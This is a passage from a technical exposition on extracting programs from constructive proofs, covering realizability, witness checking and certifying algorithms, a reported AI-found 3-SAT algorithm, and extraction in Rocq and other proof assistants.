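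Church's thesis, taken as an axiom, is a more useful example. It states that if for every x there is a y with A(x, y), then some program computes such a y from each x. To realize the axiom, suppose e realizes the "if" part. Then e(x) is a pair whose first half is a suitable y. Once we have e, we can write the program we want, which runs e on x and returns the first half of the pair. But PA refutes Church's thesis, by the same halting example that makes Church's rule fail for PA.

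The axiom is consistent with HA even though it contradicts classical arithmetic. This is because everything that HA proves from realized axioms has a realizer, and 0 = 1 has none.

A proof that a realizer exists may also fail to identify one. Miquel shows that "A or not A" has a realizer for every closed statement A. If some a realizes A, then ⟨0, a⟩ realizes the disjunction. Otherwise, every number realizes "not A", so ⟨1, 0⟩ realizes it. An intuitionist would reject this argument because it is classical, and it doesn't tell us which number to use.

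Kleene had conjectured that realizability would match intuitionistic reasoning exactly. G. F. Rose disproved this in 1953 with a formula built only from "and", "or", "implies" and "not" or a selection of them. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Recursive realizability* gives it, the formula abbreviates "not p or not q" as D and reads:

((not not D implies D) implies (not not D or not D)) implies (not not D or not D)

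Van Oosten notes that a single number realizes every statement of arithmetic that has this form, although intuitionistic logic doesn't prove the formula.

Troelstra shows that HA proves a statement to be realized exactly when the statement follows from HA together with an extended Church's thesis, in which y has to exist only for those x that satisfy some condition. The condition must contain no "or" and no "there is", because without this restriction the axiom leads to a contradiction.

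### Adding provability to the clauses

A statement can be realized without being provable in HA because of the clauses for "implies" and "for every". A realizer of "A implies B" must turn every realizer of A into a realizer of B, but HA need not prove the implication. To rule this out, a stricter definition also requires HA to prove "A implies B". It changes the clause for "for every" in the same way and leaves the other clauses unchanged.

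The soundness theorem still holds, and HA proves every statement that has a realizer in the stricter sense. Together, these two facts give the existence property. The second follows by induction on the structure of the statement. For example, if ⟨n, a⟩ realizes ∃x A(x), then a realizes A(n), so HA proves A(n) and therefore ∃x A(x).

Suppose again that HA proves ∃x A(x). By soundness, there is a strict realizer ⟨n, a⟩. Since a is a strict realizer of A(n), HA proves A(n). The disjunction property follows in the same way from the tag. Miquel points out that the extracted program is the same as before, so the stricter clauses only add to what we know about it.

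We can also require truth in place of provability. *Kleene's Realizability* (Troelstra) adds only one requirement to the clause for "implies", that the implication itself be true. For each statement, HA can then prove that the statement holds if it has a realizer of this kind. For each theorem ∃x A(x), HA also proves that a specific number ⟨n, a⟩ is such a realizer, so HA proves A(n).

Logicians usually credit the existence property of HA to Kleene's 1945 paper, as Kleene himself later did, but Van Oosten credits the first proof to Harrop. Kleene's paper contains the version of realizability with provability, which he used to prove a weak form of Church's rule. The existence property would follow easily, but Kleene did not state it there.

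### Typed programs

Kleene's realizers can be any programs, including ones that run forever on some inputs. In 1959, the logician Georg Kreisel introduced modified realizability, which allows only typed programs. A type describes the kind of input a program accepts and the kind of output it returns. These programs are written in Gödel's system T, a small language with numbers, pairs, functions and recursion, in which every program halts.

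A statement determines the type of its realizers. A realizer of "A and B" is a pair, a realizer of "A implies B" is a function from realizers of A to realizers of B, and a realizer of "there is a number x with A(x)" is a pair whose first component is a number.

Restricting realizers to system T changes which principles have them. Under Markov's principle, for example, if we can test whether any given number has property A, and it is impossible that no number has A, then some number has A. A Kleene realizer tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number with A. The two assumptions guarantee that the search ends, but give no limit on how long it takes.

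Modified realizability rules out this search. Let A(y) be "program x halts within y steps". A modified realizer would contain a function t that returns a number for every x, including programs that never halt. If x halts, it would have to do so within t(x) steps. We could then decide whether any given program x halts by running it for t(x) steps, but the halting problem is undecidable. So Markov's principle has no modified realizer, and HA can't prove it.

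Independence of premise also gains a realizer in the typed setting. This principle lets us pass from "if not A, then there is an x with B(x)" to "there is an x such that, if not A, then B(x)". A realizer of the first statement is a function that takes a realizer of "not A" and returns an x. A typed function halts on any input of the right type, so we can give it a dummy input and use the x it returns. A program of Kleene's kind might run forever on the dummy input when "not A" is false. Troelstra shows that independence of premise, Markov's principle and Church's thesis are inconsistent together over HA, so no consistent interpretation can support all three.

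### Why negations and Harrop formulas leave no code

The dummy input works because a realizer of "not A" contains no useful information. It is a function that would have to turn any realizer of A into a realizer of 0 = 1. If it is correct, A has no realizers, so the function never receives one and its output doesn't matter. A realizer of an equation contains no useful information either, because it is always 0.

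The same holds for every Harrop formula, since such a formula asserts no "or" and no "there is" of its own. Its realizers are pairs of empty pieces or functions that return empty pieces. Miquel (2014), in *Computational interpretation of proofs*, gives rules for deleting them:

- If one half of a pair is empty, keep only the other half.
- If a function needs only an empty input, keep only its output.
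- If a function returns only an empty output, delete it.

With these rules, the result for 5 in the parity example shrinks from ⟨2, ⟨1, 0⟩⟩ to the pair (2, odd). Miquel's own example is division with remainder, which says that for every x and y, if y ≠ 0, there are q and r with x = qy + r and r < y. The extracted program takes x and y and returns q and r. Without the deletions, it would also need a realizer of y ≠ 0 as input and would also return realizers of the two facts about q and r. The proof assistant Minlog extracts programs in this way.

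This makes extracted programs much smaller, because the translation can skip the whole proof of any Harrop formula. But the deleted parts still matter for correctness. The division program no longer contains the condition y ≠ 0, so it will accept y = 0 and return meaningless numbers. Similarly, if someone assumes a false Harrop lemma instead of proving it, the program will look the same as if the lemma had a proof, so the mistake can be found only by checking the proof.

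### Running the proof itself

We can also get the witness by normalizing the proof, which means removing its detours. A proof contains a detour if, for example, it establishes "A implies B" by assuming A, and then immediately applies the result to a proof of A. If we treat proofs as programs, as Martin-Löf does, this proof defines a function and then calls it. To remove the detour, we replace each use of the assumption with the proof of A. A computer runs a function call the same way, so removing a detour is a step of computation. Many authors call this view of proofs the Curry-Howard correspondence, in which a program's type is the statement it proves.

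Three facts guarantee that this produces an answer. Each step preserves the program's type. Every typed program reaches a normal form, where no steps remain. A program of number type that is in normal form, with no inputs left to fill in, is a numeral. Miquel notes that proving normal forms always exist usually relies on realizability, so the two methods are less independent than they seem.

Normalizing the proof about 5 gives the witness 2 together with a proof that 5 = 2 × 2 + 1, which the kernel can check. Realizability, especially after the deletions, gives only the 2 and the tag. But its program is smaller, and we can translate it into an ordinary programming language and run it without a proof assistant.

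Every proof term corresponds to a realizer, but there are many other realizers. One of Miquel's examples is a function that takes an integer n and returns 42 if n² + 1 = 0 and "true" otherwise. A type checker rejects it as a function into truth values, because 42 is not a truth value. But n² + 1 is never 0, so the function always returns "true" and does what the type requires. Another example is a function that searches upwards from x until it finds a prime. The typing rules of system T reject the open-ended search, though it always ends because there are infinitely many primes. In both cases, we can see that the program is correct only by using a fact about numbers that is not in the program's text.

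### Why a realizer is not a certificate

A type checker can decide whether a proof term proves a statement by going through the term piece by piece, but no program can decide in general whether a program e realizes a statement A. For example, e realizes "for every x, x = x" exactly if e halts with output 0 on every input, and a test for this would solve the halting problem. Miquel notes that even for the simple types of system T, no program can list all the correct pairs of a realizer and a type.

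A realizer may contain little information, as Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The theorem states that x^n + y^n is never equal to z^n when x, y and z are positive integers and n is an integer greater than 2. This is a Harrop formula, so it has a trivial realizer, which Miquel notes is short. We need Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem to know that it is a realizer.

A general test for whether a program realizes a statement would settle every question in arithmetic. In classical logic, every arithmetical statement is equivalent to one without "or" or "there is". Miquel shows that every program realizes this version if the original statement is true, and that no program does if it is false.

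So if a learned prover supplies a program and no proof, we have no general way to confirm that the program realizes the specification. Extraction from a proof avoids this problem because it can supply a second proof along with the program. Troelstra shows that whenever HA proves A, HA also proves that the extracted program realizes A, and that a simple computation turns the first proof into the second. The kernel can check both. We need such a proof for the program half because it has to be right on infinitely many inputs, whereas we can check the number 11 directly by decoding the pair and confirming that 5 = 2 × 2 + 1.

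## When can a witness be checked without trusting the proof?

The logical form of a claim determines whether we can check a witness just by running a test. A property is decidable if some program can test any object for it and always finishes. For example, "x is prime" is decidable, but "program x halts on every input" is not. In the table, A is a decidable property.

| Form of the claim | Example | What running a test can settle |
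|---|---|---|
| There is an x with A(x) | This number has a factor | The whole claim, once we have x |
| For every x there is a y with A(x, y) | Every whole number has an integer square root | Whether y is right for each x we try |
| There is an x such that, for every y, A(x, y) | Some sequence never reaches 1 | Only that a proposed x is wrong |
| A(x) for every x, or else an x where A(x) fails | This program never crashes, or it crashes on this input | Only the second alternative |

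### One object and one test

A number N is composite if there is a number d between 1 and N that divides it. In 1876, Édouard Lucas proved that 2^67 − 1 is composite without finding such a d. Frank Nelson Cole supplied one in 1903:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Anyone can do this multiplication, and the result doesn't depend on how Cole found the factors. If an AI prover had supplied the same factors with a thousand-page proof, we could ignore the proof. We would still have to trust the statement and our own arithmetic, but not the axioms, the kernel or the extraction.

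Checking a witness without trusting the proof is useful because kernels have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that let Lean's kernel accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. A bug like this can't affect a multiplication done outside Lean.

A test for a decidable property always finishes, but it may take too long to be useful. Chess has finitely many positions, so a program could in principle decide whether White can force at least a draw after a given opening move, but there are far too many positions for any computer to go through. If we extracted such a move from a proof, we would have a witness but would still depend on the proof to know that it was correct.

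### Checking each output

The square root program has to be right for every n. We can't test every n, but we can test each answer as it comes out:

```
checked_root(n) = z       if z² ≤ n < (z + 1)²
                  error   otherwise
                  where z = root(n)
```

This is run-time checking of the postcondition. The function checked_root never returns a wrong answer, no matter who wrote root, but it may return an error, or run forever if root does. A proof about root rules out both, which matters if the program is steering an aircraft and needs an answer in flight.

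Testing in advance can't replace the proof, even when the number of inputs is finite. A 64-bit integer has 2^64 possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Sometimes an answer is hard to test by itself but easy to test with some extra data. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. We can quickly confirm that 18 divides both numbers, but we also need to know that no larger number does. If the program also returns the numbers 4 and −5, we can calculate that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18.

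Computer scientists call a program that returns such evidence with every answer a certifying algorithm, and the evidence a certificate. The checker is usually much simpler than the program. Someone has to prove once that a valid certificate implies a correct answer, as the last sentence of the previous paragraph does for divisors, but the program itself can then come from any source.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach for LEDA, their library of algorithms, after an error in a program that tested whether a network is planar, meaning that we can draw it on paper without crossing lines. Someone sent them a planar network that the program had reported as non-planar without giving any evidence that users could check.

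A certifying algorithm meets a stronger specification than the original one. If the original requires a g that is the greatest common divisor of a and b, the stronger one requires g, u and v such that g divides a and b and ua + vb = g, so the output now includes part of what used to be in the proof.

### Why not just search for the witness?

If A is decidable, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on finds a witness whenever the claim is true, even without a constructive proof. So extraction can seem unnecessary for such claims.

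Lucas's theorem supports this objection. Suppose a constructive proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that 2^67 − 1 is prime. The proof can then produce a factor because trying every possible divisor either finds one or shows that there is none. The extracted program is a search through those divisors, which we could have written without the proof. At a hundred million divisions a second, it finds Cole's smaller factor in about two seconds.

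A search can find a better witness than the proof does. Euclid's proof that there is a prime above n takes a prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. For n = 5, n! + 1 is 121, which is 11 × 11, so the proof gives 11. A search upwards from 6 finds the smaller prime 7.

A search for a witness is only sure to end if the claim is true. After a month without success, the witness may be the next number, or there may be none. A proof of the claim gives us reason to expect the search to halt, and a classical proof is enough for anyone who accepts classical logic.

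A constructive proof often gives a bound too. Euclid's proof shows that we never need to look beyond n! + 1. In other cases the extracted program is far faster than a search. We can find u and v for two 100-digit numbers by working backwards through Euclid's method of repeated division. Gabriel Lamé proved in 1844 that the method needs at most five divisions for each digit of the smaller number, so 500 divisions are enough here. The number of candidates in a blind search for u could itself have about 100 digits.

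A search also needs a way to test each candidate, and an undecidable property has none. We could instead try pairs of a candidate t and a proof until the kernel accepts the proof as a proof of A(t). If HA proves ∃x A(x), the existence property guarantees that this search ends, and normalizing the original proof leads to such a pair directly. In PA the search may go on forever, as it would for the claim about G. Even if the search succeeds, we still rely on the proof it found, because we have no other way to check the candidate.

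### When the witness has to work for every y

A Collatz sequence starts with a positive whole number. If a number in the sequence is even, the next is half of it. If it is odd, the next is three times it plus 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every such sequence reaches 1. A counterexample would be a starting number x such that, for every y, the sequence has not reached 1 after y steps.

Suppose someone offers a 30-digit number as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture. If we run the sequence from that number and it reaches 1, the number is not a counterexample. If it hasn't reached 1 after a trillion steps, we still don't know. The witness is explicit, but we need a proof that its sequence never reaches 1.

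A certificate can sometimes take the place of that proof. If we change the rule for odd numbers to "triple and subtract 1", 5 goes to 14, 7, 20, 10 and back to 5. These five steps show that the sequence repeats forever and never reaches 1. If a sequence grew forever without repeating, we would need some other argument about infinitely many steps.

### The 3-SAT algorithm

A recent result in computer science has the same form. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r", each with three variables or their negations. The question is whether we can make every condition true by setting each variable to true or false. With n variables there are 2^n possible settings, and an exhaustive search may have to try them all.

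In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis is that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow puts it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with algorithms their AI models found. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input. Here, 2^o(n) means that the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

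OpenAI's paper claims that there are constants k and C and an algorithm that gives the right answer to every 3-SAT problem within the bound (n + m)^k × 2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)), where n is the number of variables and m is the number of conditions.

Both algorithms count the settings that work. If the count is above zero, we can use either algorithm to find one of them. We set p to true and count again. If the count is still above zero, we keep p true, and otherwise we make it false. We then do the same for each remaining variable. After n rounds we have a complete setting, which we can test by reading through the conditions. This test works however unreliable the algorithm is. There is no comparably simple test for the count itself, or for the answer that no setting works.

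The running time, however, improves on exhaustive search very slowly as n grows. If C is 1 and logarithms are base 2, then at n = 65,536, log n is 16 and log log n is 4, so the exponent is n × 4/4 = n, no better than exhaustive search. The exponent falls to half of n only at n = 2^256, a number with 78 digits.

The real algorithm needs far larger problems than that. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider uses the paper's parameters to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version in the main text tries every setting unless there are at least 2^(10^10) variables. The version that achieves the stated bound tries every setting on problems with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions. No computer could store a problem large enough to show the improvement, so anyone who timed the algorithm would see exponential growth, just as they would if ETH were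 true. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs use.

So only a proof can establish the running time, and both companies published proofs in Lean. The theorem in OpenAI's Lean proof has (log log n)² instead of log log n. With the constant again set to 1, that exponent stays below n only once n passes 2^65,536. The theorem still refutes ETH, because the ratio of the exponent to n goes to zero. Szeider checked the formal statement and judged it a correct version of the intended result, with the weaker bound.

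Reading the statement matters more here than for a factor, because we can't run anything to make up for a mistake in it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical model of a computer, while the papers gave times for a model closer to an ordinary one. In November, Carlos Toledo reported machine checks that connect the two, though some steps were still in prose. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali also helped by writing simpler proofs for people to read.

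A formal theorem of this kind can name the algorithm or only assert that one exists. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's theorem as covering exact counting, with bounds on a machine's time and memory. Neither Popular AI nor Novaknown reports which form either company's theorem takes. If a theorem only asserts existence, whether the algorithm can be extracted from the Lean proof depends on which axioms the proof uses. OpenAI's algorithm is available either way, because OpenAI's paper describes it in enough detail for Szeider to calculate when the algorithm changes its behaviour.

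Half of a witness has been available since 1973, when Leonid Levin described a way to search through programs. His method runs every possible program side by side, giving each a fixed share of the time. It tests each setting of the variables that a program outputs and stops when one works. It is only half of a witness because it never stops if no setting works. If any program finds working settings in 2^o(n) time, so does Levin's method, because it is slower only by a constant factor and the time spent testing settings and switching between programs. The constant is astronomically large. We now know that the method takes 2^o(n) time on every problem that has a solution. Computer scientists had the method for 53 years without knowing this, because they had no proof that a fast program exists.

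### "Safe, or here is a failing input"

Suppose a program always terminates, and we want to know whether it ever divides by zero. A useful answer would be either "never" or an input that makes it divide by zero.

If the tag in a realizer of this claim points to a failing input, we can run the program on that input, and a single run will expose a false alarm. If the tag indicates that the program is safe, there is no specific input to try. We can search for failures ourselves, but while finding one would refute the answer, finding none would not confirm it. A learned prover's mistakes are therefore much easier to catch when it reports a fault than when it reports none.

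No algorithm can correctly tag every program as safe or unsafe. For any program q, we can write a new program that, on input x, runs q for x steps and divides by zero if q has halted by then. The new program always terminates, and it is safe exactly when q never halts, so an algorithm that always produced the right tag would solve the halting problem. HA may still prove the "or" statement for a particular program, but by the disjunction property it then also proves one of the two sides.

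Some problems have a certificate for either answer. Suppose we want to seat guests at two tables with no two enemies at the same table. If this is possible, a seating plan shows it. If it isn't, some odd number of guests can be arranged in a ring where each is an enemy of the next. Neighbors in the ring must sit at different tables, so we have to alternate between the tables, but with an odd number the last guest ends up at the same table as the first, who is an enemy. A certifying algorithm returns either the plan or the ring, and both are easy to check.

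The two certificates can differ greatly in size. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied how far we can colour the whole numbers red and blue without giving one colour to all three numbers in any solution of a² + b² = c². They found a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824, and a short program can check it almost at once. No such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825, and their computer-generated proof of this took up about 200 terabytes.

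## How do proof assistants turn proofs into running code?

Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, can translate a proof into a program in OCaml (the default), Haskell or Scheme. Like realizability, the translation keeps the witnesses and the choices between cases and drops most of the rest.

### A sorting theorem

Consider the theorem that every list of natural numbers has a sorted permutation, meaning a list with the same elements in increasing order. In Rocq it reads:

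```
forall l : list nat,
  { m : list nat | Permutation l m /\ Sorted m }
```

The expression in braces is a type whose elements are pairs, each containing a list m and a proof that m is a sorted permutation of l. A proof of the theorem is therefore a function that takes any list l and returns such a pair.

The proof goes by induction on l. The empty list is its own sorted permutation. If l has first element h and remainder t, the induction hypothesis gives a sorted permutation of t, and we have to insert h in the right place. A lemma does this for any number h and sorted list m, by induction on m. If m is empty, the result is the list containing only h. If m starts with k, we compare h with k. When h ≤ k, we put h in front of m. Otherwise k stays in front and we insert h into the rest of m. In each case we also prove that the new list is sorted and is a permutation of h followed by m.

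With tidier names, and with OCaml's own lists and numbers, extraction gives this program, in which `h :: t` is the list with first element h and remainder t:

```
let rec insert h m = match m with
  | [] -> [h]
  | k :: rest -> if h <= k then h :: m
                 else k :: insert h rest

let rec sort l = match l with
  | [] -> []
  | h :: t -> insert h (sort t)
```

This is insertion sort. Extraction has removed the proofs about order and permutations. The lemma took a proof that m is sorted as one of its inputs, but `insert` takes only h and m. In Rocq, the comparison returns either a proof of h ≤ k or a proof of k < h, and extraction keeps only which inequality holds.

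We can also write the two functions directly in Rocq, prove separately that they sort, and then extract them. The *Extract* chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations* does this with insertion sort. Large projects often work the same way. For example, the developers of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, programmed its verified parts directly in Coq, according to *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009).

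### Data and propositions

Rocq puts data types in a universe called Set and propositions in a universe called Prop. Extraction keeps what is in Set and erases what is in Prop. Rocq also has two versions of "there is". The version with braces, used above, is data, so extraction keeps its witness. The other, written `exists m, ...`, is a proposition, so extraction erases all of it, including the witness. Someone who states the sorting theorem with `exists` gets a valid theorem but can't extract a sorting program from its proof. Rocq also has two versions of "or".

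Cruz-Filipe and Spitters, in *Program extraction from large proof developments*, give rules for sorting statements into the two universes, propositions and data. The rules closely follow the grammar of Harrop formulas, whose realizers are empty. Negations are therefore propositions, while "or" and "there is" count as data.

Erasure is safe only if the extracted program never uses an erased proof. Rocq therefore rejects any definition that examines a proof of a proposition to choose data. We can use a proof of `exists m, ...` to prove other propositions, but not to define a function that returns m, because m would be erased along with the proof.

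The rule has exceptions for propositions whose proofs can take at most one form and contain no data. Falsehood has no proofs, so a branch of a program that requires one can never run. A proof of an equation has only one possible form, so a program that examines it has only one way to continue. *MetaRocq* (Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that reverses a list whose type records its length. The function produces a list of length n + (m + 1) where its type calls for (n + 1) + m, and it uses a proof that the two lengths are equal to convert one type to the other. Extraction removes the conversion and leaves only the code that reverses the list.

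Another exception lets programmers write recursive functions whose termination isn't obvious. Rocq insists that every function halts, and normally checks this by requiring each recursive call to act on a direct part of the input. Division by repeated subtraction fails the check, since x − y is not a direct part of x. The usual remedy is an extra input, a proof that we can't go down from x forever, and the recursion then runs on that proof. Letouzey, in *Extraction in Coq*, shows that extraction removes the extra input and leaves the function a programmer would have written:

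```
let rec div x y =
  if y <= x then 1 + div (x - y) y else 0
```

In Rocq, division can also require a proof that the divisor is not 0. Letouzey uses this to show why extraction can't simply delete every proof. Without the proof, `div 0 0` is legal and harmless in Rocq because it is a function that still needs an argument, and nobody can supply a proof that 0 ≠ 0. If extraction deleted that argument, `div 0 0` would subtract 0 from 0 forever. Extraction therefore produces `fun _ -> div 0 0`, which doesn't run the division until it receives an argument.

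### What the running program depends on

After erasure, the program may not fit OCaml's type system, which is less expressive than Rocq's. Rocq allows, for example, a function whose first input determines how many more inputs it takes. Extraction handles such cases by inserting casts that switch off OCaml's type checker, so type safety there depends on extraction alone. CompCert needs no such casts because it uses only types that OCaml also has.

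The full trusted base, beyond the specification and the axioms, has these parts:

| Part | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Kernel | It accepts an invalid proof |
| Extraction | The OCaml program behaves differently from the Rocq term |
| OCaml compiler | The machine code behaves differently from the OCaml program |
| Run-time system | Memory management corrupts the program's data |
| Hand-written replacements | The OCaml code doesn't match the Rocq definition it replaces |
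| Surrounding code | An input violates a condition that extraction erased |

Kernel errors are rare. In *Coq Coq Correct!*, Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020) count about one critical bug a year in Coq. They consider these bugs very unlikely to cause trouble by accident, though someone acting in bad faith could exploit them.

People replace Rocq's number types with native ones to make extracted programs faster. Rocq's basic natural numbers are unary, so 1,000 is represented as zero followed by a thousand "next number" steps. Rocq also has a faster binary type for integers, but the processor's own arithmetic is faster still. In *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009), replacing the integers of Coq, as Rocq was then called, with OCaml's made a proof checker 7 to 10 times faster. The Rocq Prover manual warns that extraction copies replacement code into the output without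 checking even its syntax. Replacing natural numbers with machine integers also introduces overflow. On a 64-bit machine, OCaml's largest integer is 2^62 − 1, and adding 1 to it gives a negative number, so an extracted program can violate the theorem that n < n + 1.

Code that calls extracted functions can break their guarantees, because extraction erases proofs, which lets types accept more values. In Rocq, a number of type "at most 10" carries a proof that it is at most 10. In OCaml it's just a number, so a caller can pass in 11. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) describes how such a value can make extracted code reach cases that should be impossible. It also describes a function that is proved in Rocq to always return true but returns false when run. This can happen if an axiom f stands for an OCaml function that counts its own calls. In Rocq, f(0) =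 f(0) is trivially true, but in OCaml the two calls return different numbers.

### Verified extraction

In *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* (2024), Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau describe a new extractor that they wrote and proved correct in Coq. An erasure stage replaces types and proofs with a placeholder, □, which gives a program in a small untyped language called lambda-box. Further stages translate that program into an intermediate language of the OCaml compiler. They chose this language because OCaml itself has no formal specification.

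According to the developers' announcement, *Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19*, the proofs guarantee that a compiled program returns the same value that Rocq would compute, provided the program is closed, uses no axioms, and returns plain data such as a boolean or a list of numbers. This covers `sort [3; 1; 2]` but not `sort` alone, which is a function. A further theorem covers an extracted function applied to an extracted argument when both the argument and the result are plain data.

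The correctness argument for numbers starts from the same facts that ensure a proof normalizes to a numeral. It adds that OCaml's evaluation order also reaches that numeral and that erasure leaves it unchanged. The argument assumes one of these facts, that every well-typed program has a normal form. This fact implies that Rocq is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Rocq cannot prove it about itself.

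The guarantee does not hold when functions pass between extracted code and ordinary OCaml. Forster and colleagues found that even simple combinations of the two can then give wrong answers or crash with a memory error. Users also have to trust the later stages of the OCaml compiler, its run-time system, and a file that declares the types of the extracted functions. The extractor is available for everyday use. Rocq Prover's *package rocq-verified-extraction* (2026) lists version 1.0.0, published in March 2026 for Rocq 9.1.

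CertiRocq, formerly CertiCoq, compiles Rocq programs without going through OCaml. It produces either a subset of C, which CompCert can then turn into machine code, or WebAssembly, a format that web browsers run. Meier, Jensen and colleagues verified the WebAssembly stage in *CertiCoq-Wasm*. The CertiRocq project describes large parts of the compiler as verified and others as in progress. Paraskevopoulou (2026) reports in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* that an AI assistant wrote the proof for one stage.

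The compiler has practical limits too. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026), which is about software for microcontrollers, points out that deep recursion in CertiRocq's output uses up the C stack, the memory set aside for unfinished function calls. The `sort` above has one unfinished call for each list element, so a long enough list would exhaust the stack.

### Other proof assistants

Minlog gives users finer control than Coq (now Rocq) over what extraction erases. Letouzey, who took part in a comparison of several assistants on the same theorem, found Coq's division into Set and Prop more rigid and Minlog's extracted code somewhat nicer. Nuprl, like Rocq, stores each proof as a functional program. Ralph Benzinger worked on automatically analyzing how long Nuprl's extracted programs take to run.

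Agda users mostly write programs directly and compile them to Haskell. According to *Adapting the MVVM pattern to C++ frontends and Agda-based backends* (2026), the built-in compiler accepts any legal Agda code but fills the result with casts that make it hard to read. A separate tool, agda2hs, produces Haskell that people who don't know Agda can follow.

Isabelle/HOL uses classical logic, so extraction works only for proofs in a constructive part of it. Berghofer's *Program Extraction in simply-typed Higher Order Logic* describes an extractor that returns a program together with a proof of its correctness. Isabelle can check that proof, so users don't have to trust the extractor to preserve meaning. Isabelle also has a code generator for functions, which *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) counts as part of the trusted kernel. Lars Hupel built a verified alternative that produces CakeML, a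 functional language whose compiler has its own correctness proof. The compiler's proof is in HOL4, a different proof assistant, so the two correctness proofs don't quite form a single theorem.

Lean makes a similar division between data and propositions. *Peregrine* (2026) uses lambda-box as a common language for Rocq, Agda and Lean, so each new target needs only one translation. Its developers hope to eventually verify every translation path end to end.

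### What an added axiom does

If someone adds the sorting theorem as an axiom in its data form instead of proving it, the axiom is true but contains no program to extract. Rocq issues a warning and writes an exception labeled "AXIOM TO BE REALIZED" where the program should be. The OCaml code compiles but fails when it reaches the exception. The user can replace the exception with OCaml code, such as the standard library's sorting function, which then becomes part of the trusted base.

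An axiom in Prop leaves no hole in the extracted program, because extraction erases it along with everything derived from it in Prop. If we add excluded middle as a proposition, we can use classical logic to prove that the output of `sort` is sorted, and the extracted program does not change. So a proof that relies on excluded middle can still yield a witness, provided that the classical reasoning stays in the erased part. Adding excluded middle in its data form destroys program extraction, as Cruz-Filipe and Spitters observe, because no program can realize it.

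An inconsistent axiom in Prop does more harm, because it leaves no hole either. From a proof of 0 = 1 we can derive that the empty list is a sorted permutation of every list. The kernel accepts this as a proof of the sorting theorem, and extraction turns it into:

```
let sort l = []
```

The program runs without errors but returns a wrong answer for every list except the empty one. An inconsistent axiom can also produce a program that never halts. With a false proof that 0 ≠ 0, we could make the call `div 5 0`, which subtracts 0 from 5 forever. An axiom audit, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, would include the bad axiom, but someone would still have to recognize that it is inconsistent. Testing each output would also catch the wrong answers.

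### Two proofs, two speeds

As with the integer square root, different proofs of the sorting theorem give programs that run at very different speeds. One proof gives insertion sort, which makes about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million different numbers in decreasing order. Another gives merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, using at most 20 million comparisons.

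The best-documented large-scale example of program extraction is the fundamental theorem of algebra, which states that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root. A group at Nijmegen proved it constructively in Coq, following a proof by Hellmuth Kneser that contains a good method for approximating roots. In principle, extraction should give a program that computes a root as precisely as we like.

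At first the computer ran out of resources during extraction itself. Part of the difficulty is that some proofs about real numbers are data. A proof that x < y has to supply a definite gap between the two numbers, and a program that computes 1/x needs such a gap between x and 0. The group had therefore treated all their predicates as data, and extraction kept every proof. Cruz-Filipe and Spitters moved equality and ≤, which amount to negations, into Prop. More than 90% of the proof terms went with them, and extraction succeeded for the first time. They then changed definitions and proofs to shrink the program:

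| Change | Program size afterwards |
|---|---|
| First successful extraction | 15 MB |
| Define convergence with ≤ instead of < | 8 MB |
| Rewrite the inequalities in Kneser's lemma | 6.5 MB |
| Treat division as a partial function | 3.4 MB |
| Various small changes | 3.0 MB |

Rewriting the inequalities required little change to the mathematics. The original proof of a < b might go through a < x₁ < x₂ < x₃ < b, so the program computes four gaps. If we instead prove a ≤ x₃ and x₃ < b, it computes one.

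Making the extracted program smaller did not make it usable. In *A Large-Scale Experiment in Executing Extracted Programs*, Cruz-Filipe and Letouzey (2005) tried to compute a root of x² − 2 with it, and it was still running after a week. The program was too complicated to diagnose as a whole, so they studied smaller programs from the same library.

One extracted program computed the number e as the sum of 1/n!. The first five approximations appeared immediately, but the seventh didn't finish in an hour, because the program computed factorials in unary. It also recomputed them to prove that they weren't zero. After Cruz-Filipe and Letouzey rewrote these proofs and let the program work with fractions directly, it reached the 140th approximation, with 241 correct digits, in under five minutes. The computer algebra system Mathematica took 17 milliseconds to run the same algorithm on a slower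 machine.

The other program computed √2 by narrowing an interval in which x² − 2 changes sign. The classical method checks the sign at the midpoint, but no program can decide whether an arbitrary real number is positive, negative or zero. The library's proof covered a very general class of functions and avoided this problem by searching for a nearby point where the function isn't zero. The program took over 52 hours to produce the first useful approximation.

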